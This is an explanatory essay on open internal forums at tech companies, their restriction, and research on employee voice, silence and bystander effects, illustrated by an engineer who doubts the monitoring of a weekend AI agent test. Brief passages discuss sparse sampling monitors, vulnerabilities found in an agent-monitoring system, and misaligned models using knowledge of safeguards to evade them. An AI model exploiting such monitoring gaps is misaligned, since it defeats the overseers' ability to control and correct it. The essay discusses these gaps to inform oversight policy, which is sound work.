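# Open internal discussion forums at tech companies and their restriction

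## What an open internal forum is and what it could do for safety

An open internal forum, or open forum, is a meeting, channel or message board inside a company where any employee can address the whole staff or a large part of it. Several large technology companies made these forums a routine part of work. Staff could question executives in front of everybody, vote on each other's questions and argue about company policy on boards that thousands of colleagues read. Some of these companies later restricted their forums, for reasons including harassment and leaks, and employees objected that they had lost a way of stopping bad decisions.

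Some of those decisions concern safety. An engineer who suspects that a product is dangerous needs to tell someone who can act on it, and an open forum is one way to do so. The usual alternative is a formal escalation route, a defined procedure for sending concerns to a named person or body that must deal with them, such as a compliance office or a board committee.

Employee voice is the scholarly term for raising suggestions, concerns or doubts at work with the aim of changing something. Organizational silence occurs when employees commonly withhold concerns because they expect speaking up to be useless or dangerous. A group has psychological safety when its members share the belief that nobody will punish or humiliate them for speaking up. In *A spiral of voice?*, a study of a Danish bank's discussion board, Madsen and Johansen (2019) distinguish upward dissent, which goes to someone with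 the power or competence to act, from lateral dissent, which goes to colleagues without it, and displaced dissent, which goes to people outside the company. A private word with the boss is upward dissent, and complaining to coworkers over lunch is lateral. A post on an open forum is both, because it reaches managers and colleagues at the same time.

### Four common forms

At an all-hands meeting, executives take questions from staff in a hall or on a video call. Everyone hears the answer, and it comes from someone with authority. But there is time for perhaps ten questions, and it takes some nerve to ask an awkward one in front of the whole staff.

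A voted question list eases both difficulties. Employees submit written questions, colleagues vote on them, and the questions with the most votes go to the executives. Everyone can see from the vote count how many people wanted an answer. But because the list ranks questions by popularity, a question about the logging of one test, which forty people understand, will usually lose to a question about pay.

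Message boards, and the enterprise social networks that grew out of them, run continuously. An enterprise social network is a company's internal platform for posts, comments and groups, such as Workplace or Viva Engage. Leonardi, Huysman and Steinfield, in *Enterprise Social Media*, define the technology partly by workers' ability to broadcast a message to everyone and to look up what anyone else has posted whenever they choose. Workers can also broadcast by email, but a newcomer can't look up an argument that took place over email last year.

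The company-wide chat and document system is the least orderly of the four, because employees debate their work in the same Slack channels, shared documents or wiki where they do it. Catherine Turco, a scholar of organizations at MIT, studied a software firm of this kind, which she called TechCo. She spent ten months there and interviewed 76 employees, according to MIT Sloan's *A look inside a “conversational firm”*. strategy+business' *Can conversation supplant bureaucracy?* reports that TechCo's main channel was an internal wiki. In such a system, a doubt can appear right beside the plan it concerns, or in one of several hundred channels that the relevant person never opens.

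### One doubt on two routes

Suppose Ines, an engineer at an AI company, reads the plan for a test of an unreleased model. The model will work over a weekend as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself. An automatic monitor will check one in twenty of its actions, and nobody is on duty to read the alerts before Monday. Ines thinks this is too little oversight. She may be wrong, since there could be a second monitor that the plan doesn't mention.

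Suppose first that Ines posts four sentences in a channel that the whole research staff can read. Hundreds of people might see them, but few will write anything. Da Cunha and Orlikowski (2008) note in *Performing catharsis*, a study of a petroleum company's online forum, that a core group often writes most of the messages in such forums and many others only read. Nobody has to answer Ines, and so far the record is only a dated post under her name.

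Not every post starts a broad discussion. Madsen and Johansen collected four months of posts at the Danish bank, which drew 522 comments and 3,443 likes, and 42 of the 72 posts grew into discussions with a wide range of employees. Suppose Ines's post does too. A colleague writes that his own test had the same gap last month. The author of the monitoring software explains that a second monitor exists but covers only network traffic. Sixty people add a thumbs-up. The manager in charge of the test still doesn't have to reply, but he now has a reason to, because his superiors may be reading. Madsen and Johansen found that the visibility and persistence of posts forced managers at the bank to react. However, they had chosen a bank with a reputation for open communication, and they leave open whether the same happens where speaking up is less safe.

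Ines also puts her question on the list for Thursday's all-hands meeting. It gets enough votes, and the head of research promises in front of everyone to look into it. Nobody writes down who will do it or by when, and the test starts on Friday. That leaves only a thread and perhaps a recording, which a later engineer could find if she knew to search for them.

Now suppose that Ines takes a formal escalation route instead. Procedures differ between companies, but OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is a convenient model because it is public and detailed, and its examples of AI safety concerns include weaknesses in monitoring. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the earlier version. OpenAI says that judging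 a safety concern takes a lot of context, so it recommends starting with ordinary conversation. If Ines has tried that, or is uncomfortable with it, she can go to the Compliance team or to its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. At this point only a few people know of her doubt.

The Compliance team tracks the concern and reviews it with experts in the subject. It only asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and finding that they are wouldn't establish that one action in twenty is enough. The team may conclude that the right people are already deciding. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It tells Ines when the review has ended, which may be long after the weekend. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and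 give an update within thirty days, but it sets no such periods for AI safety concerns.

California law, as printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), requires large frontier developers to give employees an anonymous internal process for good-faith reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the state's AI transparency rules. The developer must send the person who reported a monthly update and share the disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A single minimal monitoring plan may well not meet these requirements.

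The formal route leaves a case file that someone had to take responsibility for, which nobody had to do for the thread. But Ines's colleagues can't read the file, so the engineer whose test had the same gap last month never learns that someone else had the same problem. The person who wrote the monitoring software may never hear the question unless Compliance thinks to ask him.

### Four things a forum can do

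By the end of the open version, the forum may have helped Ines in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A post on an open internal forum may reveal a gap in monitoring to someone who can fix it and didn't know about it. The post needs to reach just one such person, so having two thousand readers helps only by making it more likely that one of them is the right person.

A forum can also show employees that others share their worry. Bishop and Levine (1999), in *Computer-Mediated Communication as Employee Voice*, interviewed employees of a large high-technology company and concluded that online discussion strengthened their voice by reaching the whole company and by helping them form interest groups. Knowing that others are worried can give employees courage and help them organize, but it is weak evidence about the monitor. The manager can learn that his staff are uneasy from sixty thumbs-up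 by people who have never seen the test plan, but he learns what the monitor covers from the one comment by the software's author.

A forum puts pressure on a decision when executives would lose something by ignoring the question. Sometimes they give way. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, based on internal Slack messages. But the right to speak does not necessarily bring a share in deciding. At TechCo, the lowest-ranking employees commented on executives' proposals but had no right to make the decisions. Most of them understood this and were content with it, according to an LSE review of Turco's book.

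Last, employees use forums to vent. Da Cunha and Orlikowski studied a company, which they call Epsilon, during a merger and a cost-cutting programme that eliminated more than 500 white-collar jobs. Employees filled the company's online board with criticism of management. Posting helped them cope with anger and loss of face, which reduced their motivation to act against the changes and made the changes easier to carry out. It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere, because the study covered one company and no senior manager ever posted on its board. The same anger might have had a different effect on a forum where executives had to answer.

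A forum can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. A thread may reveal a gap to the one engineer who closes it that afternoon, without attracting likes or putting pressure on anybody. Another may gather a thousand votes over a danger that every executive already knew about and had decided to accept. Employees may leave a meeting feeling much better while the test runs as planned. They can also come away feeling worse, and the article *Mind the channel!* points to earlier research in which channels for employee voice failed and left people disillusioned or frustrated. Judging what a forum does for safety therefore requires finding out what reached whom and what that person did next. The number of posts and the warmth of the debate are poor measures of this.

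### Ways of restricting a forum

Management can narrow a forum without closing it. The table follows each method through to Ines's post.

| Restriction | What management does | What it could mean for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Banning topics | Puts certain subjects off limits on company channels | If the ban covers criticism of unreleased products, she can't post |
| Moderating | Deletes, hides or locks posts, or approves them in advance | The post disappears after an hour and takes the replies with it |
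| Removing votes or counts | Stops displaying likes, votes or numbers of readers | Colleagues read her doubt but can't tell how many share it |
| Filtering questions | Selects, merges or rewords questions before a meeting | A question about one weekend test turns into a question about safety in general |
| Meeting less often | Moves from a weekly meeting to a monthly or quarterly one | The test is over before anyone can ask about it |
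| Limiting access | Splits channels by team or by level of clearance | The colleague with the same gap in another team never sees the post |
| Punishing posters | Warns, suspends or dismisses employees for what they wrote | Her post stays up, and the next engineer decides not to write one |

Limiting access is often part of a wider policy of compartmentalization, under which employees get only the information they need for their work. In the United States, labour law bars companies from retaliating against employees for protected concerted activity, which means joint action over working conditions. A complaint about a model test may or may not count as a complaint about working conditions.

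Companies have real reasons to restrict internal forums. People invest part of their identity in the views they post, so challenges from colleagues can turn into personal attacks, and long disputes can leave members alienated from the group, as da Cunha and Orlikowski report from earlier studies. An employer that leaves harassment up on its own platform fails the people being harassed. Distraction is also easy to underestimate, since a thread that 5,000 employees each read for six minutes takes up 500 working hours. Any of those employees could also copy the thread to a journalist.

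The security argument is even stronger at an AI company, because a post that describes a gap in monitoring shows every reader where the gap is. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats employees who might steal or misuse a model as one of two main threats. It advises companies to report their safeguards against insiders to regulators confidentially, since a published account could show a malicious insider how to get around them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that details of safeguards could help misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, evade those safeguards. This warning concerns disclosure outside the company, but an AI agent with access to the company's chat would have the same advantage.

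Employees answer that the people who judge a post disruptive are often the people it criticizes, and that a rule against harassment or leaks can silence ordinary dissent. It is hard for outsiders to establish a company's motives. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that when OpenAI dismissed the three in the autumn of 2026, it cited mishandling of sensitive information and denied that speaking out had played any part. The researchers worried that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

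The security argument seems to justify fewer restrictions than companies might want. A limit on technical detail would address most of the concern. Ines, for example, could write that she doubts the weekend test has enough monitoring, and ask who is responsible, without giving the sampling rate. Hiding the vote count or holding fewer meetings would do little for security, so companies would need another reason to do either.

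### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, use those models internally before releasing them, usually for weeks or months, according to Delaney and colleagues. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Before release, no outside customer can find a model's faults. Meanwhile, the models do sensitive work, which Charnock and colleagues say includes generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure.

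So the people who first notice a problem are likely to be employees, or at least others with inside access. Charnock and colleagues mention a staff member of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Gaps of the kind Ines suspects do exist, and finding these required inside access.

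In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, because the companies hold substantial private information about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They thought ordinary whistleblower protection was little help because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses, which forbid employees to criticize the company, where these block criticism about risk. They also asked for both an anonymous reporting process and "a culture of open criticism", while accepting that trade secrets need protection.

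California has since legislated for part of this. A formal route helps only those who know about it, though, and AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know their own company's policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that extending protection to contractors and third parties may burden developers with setting up more reporting channels. The state's transparency law requires developers to send the regulator summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Because the developer writes these summaries, the regulator won't learn about Ines's doubt from them if it never got beyond her own team.

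## What research says about speaking up and staying silent

A doubt may never reach other teams because nobody voices it. For more than fifty years, scholars have studied why people keep doubts to themselves, often looking at hospitals, factories and offices outside the technology industry.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the basic vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organization getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave and so makes voice more likely. Hirschman also saw that someone who can easily leave has less reason to endure the unpleasantness of complaining, but that her employer has more reason to listen if she does. Both effects should be strong at an AI company whose engineers could easily find work at a competitor. If Ines, who doubts that a weekend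 test has enough monitoring, takes such a job, her old employer may never learn of her doubts.

A dissatisfied employee could also stay and say nothing. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites research after Hirschman's that found dissatisfied people often do something other than speak up.

### How silence becomes normal

Two of these scholars, Morrison and Milliken, had already proposed that silence can be the usual response of a whole workforce. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of a theory they published in 2000, attributes this to top managers. It argues that managers dislike negative feedback, especially from subordinates, because it seems less accurate than criticism from above and more threatening to their authority. Many also hold unspoken beliefs that employees look after themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is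 a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions to themselves, rarely ask for opinions and treat an objection to a plan as resistance to change. Employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and managers may mistake their silence for agreement. Employees also become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

Morrison and Milliken expect this climate to grow stronger where employees have a lot of contact with each other. In their example, an employee dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion. The two events may be unrelated, but the story spreads and people come to believe that the company punishes dissent. An open forum would presumably spread that story faster than word of mouth, and it would also let everyone see which questions were ignored. So a forum can discourage employees from speaking up as well as encourage them, depending on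 what happens to the people who use it.

Morrison and Milliken built their theory from earlier research, and the figures in the short version show only that the problem is common. For instance, they cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

For the 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes for 25 to 45 minutes each. They asked about specific times when the employees had kept a concern from those above them, and what the employees thought would have happened if they had spoken up. Thirty-four remembered at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Others could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, and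 most of these could discuss their own tasks but not wider problems in the organization.

Fifteen people had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, fourteen about problems in how the organization worked or ideas for improving it, and eight about ethics or fairness. A safety doubt can fit several of these categories. For example, a question about who reads the alerts over the weekend is also a comment on the manager who planned the test. One man at a non-profit organization said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

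The reasons for staying silent had more to do with colleagues than with punishment. Twelve people feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and eleven feared damage to relationships they needed. Ten thought speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight didn't want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Many gave more than one reason.

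Milliken and colleagues speculate that when an employee is labeled a troublemaker, her coworkers trust her less, so they leave her out of discussions and help her less. In their account, her work then suffers, and eventually her career does too. This can happen without any manager punishing her, so a company could keep a promise not to retaliate and still leave most of these fears in place.

They suggest a channel outside the ordinary hierarchy, such as an ombudsman who keeps the employee's name confidential. An open forum doesn't offer that confidentiality, but an employee who posts there might look less like a lone complainer if a few colleagues with the same concern replied. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

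The study relied on the memories of a small, young group of volunteers who knew it was about speaking up. The researchers suspect that respondents, if anything, understated their silence, because MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up. Later work supports the finding about futility. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one among healthcare workers, and concluded that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence. An open forum might not relieve that feeling if nothing employees say there ever leads to change.

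### Why better teams can report more errors

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard scholar of organizations, set out in the 1990s to show that well-led hospital units make fewer mistakes with drugs. Her results pointed the other way. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, describes how trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals over six months. They read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports. The rates they found ran from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson also sent a survey about the units to 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, and 159 returned it. Units that thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching had higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly,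 and 0 that they had nothing to do with each other.)

Edmondson thought staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. This is persuasive because errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with good coaching, while errors that also turned up in the charts correlated at 0.31, which could be chance with only eight units. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes and got the same order with one exception. Edmondson still accepted that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors people detected.

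The same difficulty affects any count of safety concerns at a technology company. If management restricts a forum in March and finds half as many posts about risky tests by June, the tests may have improved, or engineers may have stopped mentioning them. Both explanations are also possible when the compliance office receives no reports.

In a larger study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She studied psychological safety within teams, where the risks include asking for help and admitting an error. She asked members, for instance, whether their team held mistakes against people. She also collected ratings from 135 managers outside the teams who received their work.

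Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with the teams' own reports of learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and talking about errors, and at 0.60 with outside managers' ratings of the same behaviour. The lower figure is more convincing because different people rated safety and behaviour. Neither correlation proves that safety came first, since a team may come to feel safe after discussing its errors without anyone suffering for it.

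Edmondson found that psychological safety varied between teams in the same company, so a claim that a company has an open culture may be true of only some of its teams. She also distinguished psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close-knit group can be less willing to challenge each other.

It is unclear how far the idea of psychological safety applies to a forum. Team members know each other and have seen how the others react to bad news. An employee may feel safe with the six people she works with and still not want to post in front of two thousand strangers, one of whom may decide her next promotion.

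### Unspoken rules about the boss

Employees also bring assumptions about speaking up that may have little to do with their current manager. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. People take these beliefs for granted, so they have little reason to check them. The researchers began with interviews in a large corporation, where employees hesitated to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. The researchers then used a survey to see how widely the beliefs applied.

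*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists five beliefs about speaking up at work that researchers identified. Employees assume that the boss identifies with the practice they want to criticize. They think they need solid data or a solution before they speak. They also think they shouldn't go over the boss's head, and that they shouldn't embarrass the boss. They expect speaking up to have bad consequences for them.

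A post on an open forum can break all of these rules at once. If Ines writes that the monitoring looks thin, the manager who designed the test may take it personally, and his own superiors can see his reaction. A formal report also goes over his head, but it doesn't criticize him in public. A private message to him breaks the fewest rules, which may be why so many people start there.

The rule about solid data probably does the most to keep employees from raising safety doubts. Ines doesn't know whether a second monitor exists, and she can't find out without asking. If she waits for proof, the weekend will be over. An invitation to ask unfinished questions might help, though employees would have to see a few colleagues ask one without coming to harm.

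### When everyone already knows

Besides fear and futility, people may also keep quiet because they assume somebody else will speak. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, best known from emergencies, where a witness is less likely to help when others are present. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, propose that the same happens at work. The more widely an employee thinks a problem is known, the less likely she is to tell a manager about it.

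Three studies described by the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019) found that people were less willing to raise problems they saw as open secrets. One surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, and the other two were experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The result held in all three after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. A company could therefore remove the fear of speaking up and show that it acts on complaints, and its employees might still leave an obvious problem for someone else to raise.

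Hussain and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger when an employee's peers have good relationships with managers, because the employee is then more likely to think a peer has already raised the issue. By this reasoning, issues that many employees know about are especially likely to go unreported at a company with approachable executives.

This seems likely to happen on a forum that everyone reads. Before anyone has posted, an engineer may assume that in a company where people argue about everything, someone would already have mentioned a gap this obvious. After the post appears, each of the sixty people who added a thumbs-up to Ines's message can likewise assume that another of them has spoken to the manager or filed a report. This is an inference from the studies, which looked at work teams, a laboratory task and an imagined scenario rather than a message board with thousands of readers.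 If it is right, a formal escalation route has an advantage once someone uses it, because someone is then responsible for the concern.

A doubt that only one person holds may never come up in a group discussion. Edmondson cites 1987 work by Stasser and Titus, which found that group discussions consist mostly of information the members already share. People may therefore talk at length about what everyone knows, each assuming that somebody has told the boss, and never hear a fact that only one person knows. Voting probably makes this worse in a forum, because colleagues can more easily support a worry they recognize than one they would need an hour to understand.

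### A model of who speaks after whom

Whether someone speaks up can depend on whether others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple model of this kind of decision in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will start alone, while a cautious person joins only after many others have.

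The same model can describe employees posting criticism instead of rioting. In a group of 100, each employee has a threshold, which is the number of others who must post before they will, and the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with threshold 0 posts first, which prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, until all 100 have posted. If the employee with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the discussion would end after the first post, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two.

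Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. When n people have spoken, F(n) people are willing to speak, and the process stops as soon as F(n) equals n. In the original group, F(n) is n + 1 for every n up to 99, so one more person is ready at each step. In the altered group, F(1) is 1, so the process stops after one person has spoken.

The average threshold is 49.5 in the original group and 49.51 in the altered one. A survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the groups, even though the original group would revolt and only one employee in the altered group would protest.

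The model can also show what happens when staff can vote or management intervenes. The cases below assume that people count only the voices they can see and that nobody posts twice.

| Starting group | What changes | How many people post |
|---|---|---|
| Altered group | One employee with threshold 2 clicks a visible vote after the first post, and others count it as a voice | 100 |
| Altered group | The same employee votes, but the company hides votes | 1 |
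| Original group | A moderator deletes the first post before anyone reads it | 1, and nothing remains to read |
| Original group | A moderator deletes one post after 40 people have posted | 40, because the next person needs 40 voices and sees 39 |
| Original group | The employee with threshold 0 receives a warning and stays silent | 0 |

Voting takes little effort, but a vote can matter because it shows support from someone who wasn't yet ready to write. Tools such as Google's Dory, where employees vote on questions for executives, make this support visible. Deletion has the most effect when it comes early. The worst case is the last row, where warning one person keeps 99 others quiet even if none of them hears about it.

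This calculation uses imaginary people and is not a finding about Google, Meta or any other company. Real thresholds aren't spaced so neatly, and a real group would usually contain several people willing to go first. A deleted post can also lower colleagues' thresholds by making them angry enough to speak sooner, which the calculation leaves out. It also gives every voice equal weight, regardless of how much the speaker knows.

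The model does show that the number of people who speak can be a very poor guide to the number who are worried. Executives who see one post from a group of 100 employees can't conclude that the other 99 are content. They also can't conclude from 100 posts that the danger is greater, because a group that produces 100 posts may hold almost the same views about it as a group that produces one.

Granovetter's model and the bystander effect are compatible. In the model, people are more likely to speak up when more others have spoken, while the bystander effect makes them less likely to speak up when more others know about the problem. An employee who sees that 3,000 colleagues have read a document and none has objected has both reasons to stay quiet.

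A long thread also does little good if nobody on it can act. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, a study of managers and professionals in several industries by Detert, Burris and colleagues, found that how useful speaking up is for producing action depends on whether employees speak to peers or superiors, and whether those listeners are inside or outside the unit. A long thread is therefore mainly useful for putting pressure on someone who can act and already knows about the problem, but would prefer to do nothing.

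### Seeing who knows what, and being seen

The best evidence for internal platforms is that they help employees find the right person to talk to. Paul Leonardi studied a credit card company that was introducing an enterprise social network. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Unexpected Payoffs of Employee “Eavesdropping”* identifies the company as Discover Financial Services. Social Media Today reports that it had 15,000 employees and that Leonardi compared two similar groups, one in marketing and one in operations. Before the launch, he asked both groups what and whom their colleagues knew. Only one group then got access to the network, for six months. Its members became more accurate about who knew what and whom, because they could see exchanges between other people that email would have hidden.

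Leonardi calls this communication visibility in *Social Media, Knowledge Sharing, and Innovation*. Leonardi (2015) similarly found that employees at a large telecommunications firm got knowledge more easily from colleagues they had never dealt with, because they had seen those colleagues talk to others on the platform and knew how to approach them. In *Social Media and the Development of Shared Cognition*, Leonardi (2018) used another field experiment to test whether people with access also come to agree about what their coworkers know.

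Ines could benefit from an open channel months before she has any doubt. If she once read an argument there about network traffic, she already knows who wrote the monitoring software and can ask him directly, so she may never need to post. When a company splits its channels by team, employees lose this background knowledge along with the public arguments, and they don't complain because they don't know what they missed. But Leonardi measured what people knew about each other, not whether they passed on doubts about safety.

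Being watched can also lead people to hide what they are doing and make them less productive. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in China with open production lines. The workers had found better ways of doing their jobs, but they hid them from anyone who might object by returning to the official method when watched. When Bernstein had curtains put around some of the lines, the workers behind them became more productive.

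Phone assembly is very different from discussion on Slack, but the same mechanism seems plausible there. Engineers who know that executives, lawyers and possibly journalists will read a channel may post only polished messages and move the real discussion to private ones. A small team channel could work like Bernstein's curtain, letting six people examine a half-formed doubt and raise it in the wider forum once it makes sense. But the doubt may never reach that forum, especially if each of the six assumes that someone else has passed it on.

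### What carries over to large engineering companies

Much of the direct evidence on internal message boards is old or comes from a single organization. The studies of forums at the Danish bank, the petroleum company and the high-technology company all appeared before 2020.

More recent studies address the question only indirectly. The Institute for Public Relations' *How can developing information sharing networks engage employees in the workplace* summarizes a 2022 survey of 400 full-time employees in the United States. Those who exchanged information with more coworkers, and with coworkers at more levels of the hierarchy, were more likely to speak up. An open forum might widen an employee's network, but the survey measured contacts in general rather than forum use, and outspoken people may already have more contacts. Another study summarized by the Institute is about enterprise social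 media, but it covers innovation, and employees usually find it easier to post new ideas than to criticize their boss.

Of these findings, the one that people stay quiet about open secrets probably applies best to tech companies, because part of the evidence came from a large electronics company and the experiments had consistent results. Fear for one's reputation among colleagues is also likely to matter wherever engineers depend on each other's help. The caution about counting reports, drawn from the hospital study, applies anywhere because it concerns how reporting works.

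Other results may differ in a frontier AI company. An engineer who can find another job quickly has less to fear from dismissal than a nurse or a factory worker, though she may have more to lose if she holds unvested shares. Some employees joined because they worry about dangerous AI, and their thresholds for speaking about it may be unusually low. They may also be unusually loyal to a company they believe is more careful than its rivals. Hirschman's theory doesn't settle whether that loyalty would lead them to complain or to give management the benefit of the doubt.

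None of these studies compared how the same technical safety doubt fares in a forum with thousands of readers and through a formal channel, or measured what happens to such doubts when a company hides votes, deletes posts or stops holding meetings. A company could answer part of this itself by hiding the vote counts on a random half of its technical threads for three months and recording how often, and how soon, doubts reached someone able to check them. Those records would miss the doubts that nobody posted, so someone would still have to interview employees in confidence, as Milliken and her colleagues did, about what they had kept to themselves.

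## How Google's TGIF, Dory and Memegen worked

Before 2019, Google had all four kinds of open forum at once. Employees questioned the founders at TGIF, a weekly all-hands meeting, and voted on which questions to ask using a tool called Dory. They made fun of the company on Memegen, an image board, and argued on mailing lists about documents that almost any employee could open.

### TGIF and Dory

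Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of human resources, told Knowledge at Wharton that the company began holding TGIF meetings when it had about fifty employees. He described the routine in cpjobs' *Laszlo Bock explains how Google drives innovation through transparency*. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, spent 30 minutes updating the whole company, then took questions for another 30. Anyone could ask about anything, including the chairs and the lunch menus. Google later moved the meeting to Thursday afternoon in California so that staff in Asia could join by video on their Friday.

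Employees used the meeting to challenge executives, according to Manu Cornet, an engineer who joined Google in 2007 and drew comics about the company for his colleagues. Cornet (2018) recalls in *Glitches in Wonderland* a company gathering in late 2010 where Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, announced a cash bonus and changes to pay. Most of the audience cheered, but a "grumpy vocal minority" still had questions.

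Dory began as a tool for collecting questions at Google's many technical talks. As audiences grew, there was too little time for questions, and people in other offices found it hard to take part. An engineer, whom Digital Trends' *Google Moderator Finds the Best Questions* names as Taliver Heath, built the tool in the part of his working week that Google let him spend on his own projects. He explained it in the post announcing its public version (Google, 2008). Anyone attending a talk could submit a question, other people voted on whether the speaker should get it, and the most popular questions rose to the top. Colleagues named the tool after the fish in *Finding Nemo* that keeps asking questions, and it soon spread to the weekly all-hands meeting.

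The move to TGIF opened voting to the whole company. People at a lecture on ranking images had mostly come because they knew or cared about the subject.

According to an undated Google help page, which may describe a later version of Dory, users can vote questions down as well as up. This could put contentious questions at a disadvantage. If Dory subtracts downvotes from upvotes, a question with 300 upvotes and 260 downvotes scores 40 and ranks below one with 50 upvotes and no downvotes, even though six times as many people want it answered. Organizers of some events also review questions before anyone else can see them, according to the same page.

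Google's leaders usually answered the questions with the most votes, according to Fortune (2024), which cited Business Insider. If an executive had skipped the top question, everyone who had voted for it would have seen. Schmidt and Jonathan Rosenberg, who had helped run the system, make a stronger claim in their book *How Google Works*. According to SuperSummary's summary, they write that the toughest questions rose to the top and that Page and Brin addressed them.

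### Memegen

Two engineers, Colin McMillen and Jonathan Feinberg, created Memegen in October 2010. WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud* describes how it worked. An employee chose or uploaded an image, typed a caption over it and posted it under a work username. Colleagues replied and voted the meme up or down. Popular memes rose to the top of the page, and unpopular ones quickly dropped out of sight. Some images became templates whose meaning regular readers knew, so the picture alone could signal selfish behaviour, for instance.

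Christopher Fong, a former partnerships manager, remembers employees rushing to Memegen during TGIF, while Page and Brin were speaking, to post whether they agreed and to vote on each other's reactions. He said people wrote what they were "thinking, but embarrassed or afraid to say". They posted under their own usernames, but humour may have given them some cover, since an employee who fears being called a troublemaker can pass off a caption as a joke more easily than a memo.

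An executive could learn from Memegen within minutes that employees disliked a remark. It was a poor measure of overall employee opinion, because only visitors to the board voted and a meme could win votes just for being funny.

Executives still seem to have liked Memegen. *Eric Schmidt on Memegen and Google Culture*, by Lauren Weinstein, a consultant to Google, quotes a passage from *How Google Works* that praises Memegen for being funny while getting to the heart of controversies in the company. Much of what employees posted was probably milder than that. Most of the memes in a batch leaked to BuzzFeed appeared friendly to Google and made fun of rivals such as Facebook and Yahoo, according to Search Engine Land's *SEARCH LOLZ*, though the leaker may have picked them for that reason.

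### What employees could read

Kowitt (2019) reports in *Inside Google's Civil War* that Google also had tens of thousands of message boards and mailing lists, on subjects ranging from engineering to cats. An internal version of Google+, the company's social network, let employees share opinions without the risk of accidentally publishing confidential information.

Google employees had plenty to discuss because nearly all internal documents were open to them. TechCentral lists notes from brainstorming sessions, candid evaluations of projects, design documents and strategic business plans. A programmer working on Search could look at the Google Maps code and reuse part of it to fix a bug. The idea came from open-source software, whose developers publish their code so that anyone can improve it. Sensitive data such as users' information stayed closed.

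This access matters for safety because it lets an employee check a doubt before voicing it. Ines, for instance, can't find out whether the weekend test has a second monitor without asking someone. At Google in 2010, she could probably have checked the design document. She could then have dropped the matter without bothering anyone if there was a second monitor, or raised it with the solid data that many employees think they need before they speak up. Employees could also use this access to build a case against a project, as some did in 2018 over work for the Pentagon and a search engine for China.

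### The case for openness and its condition

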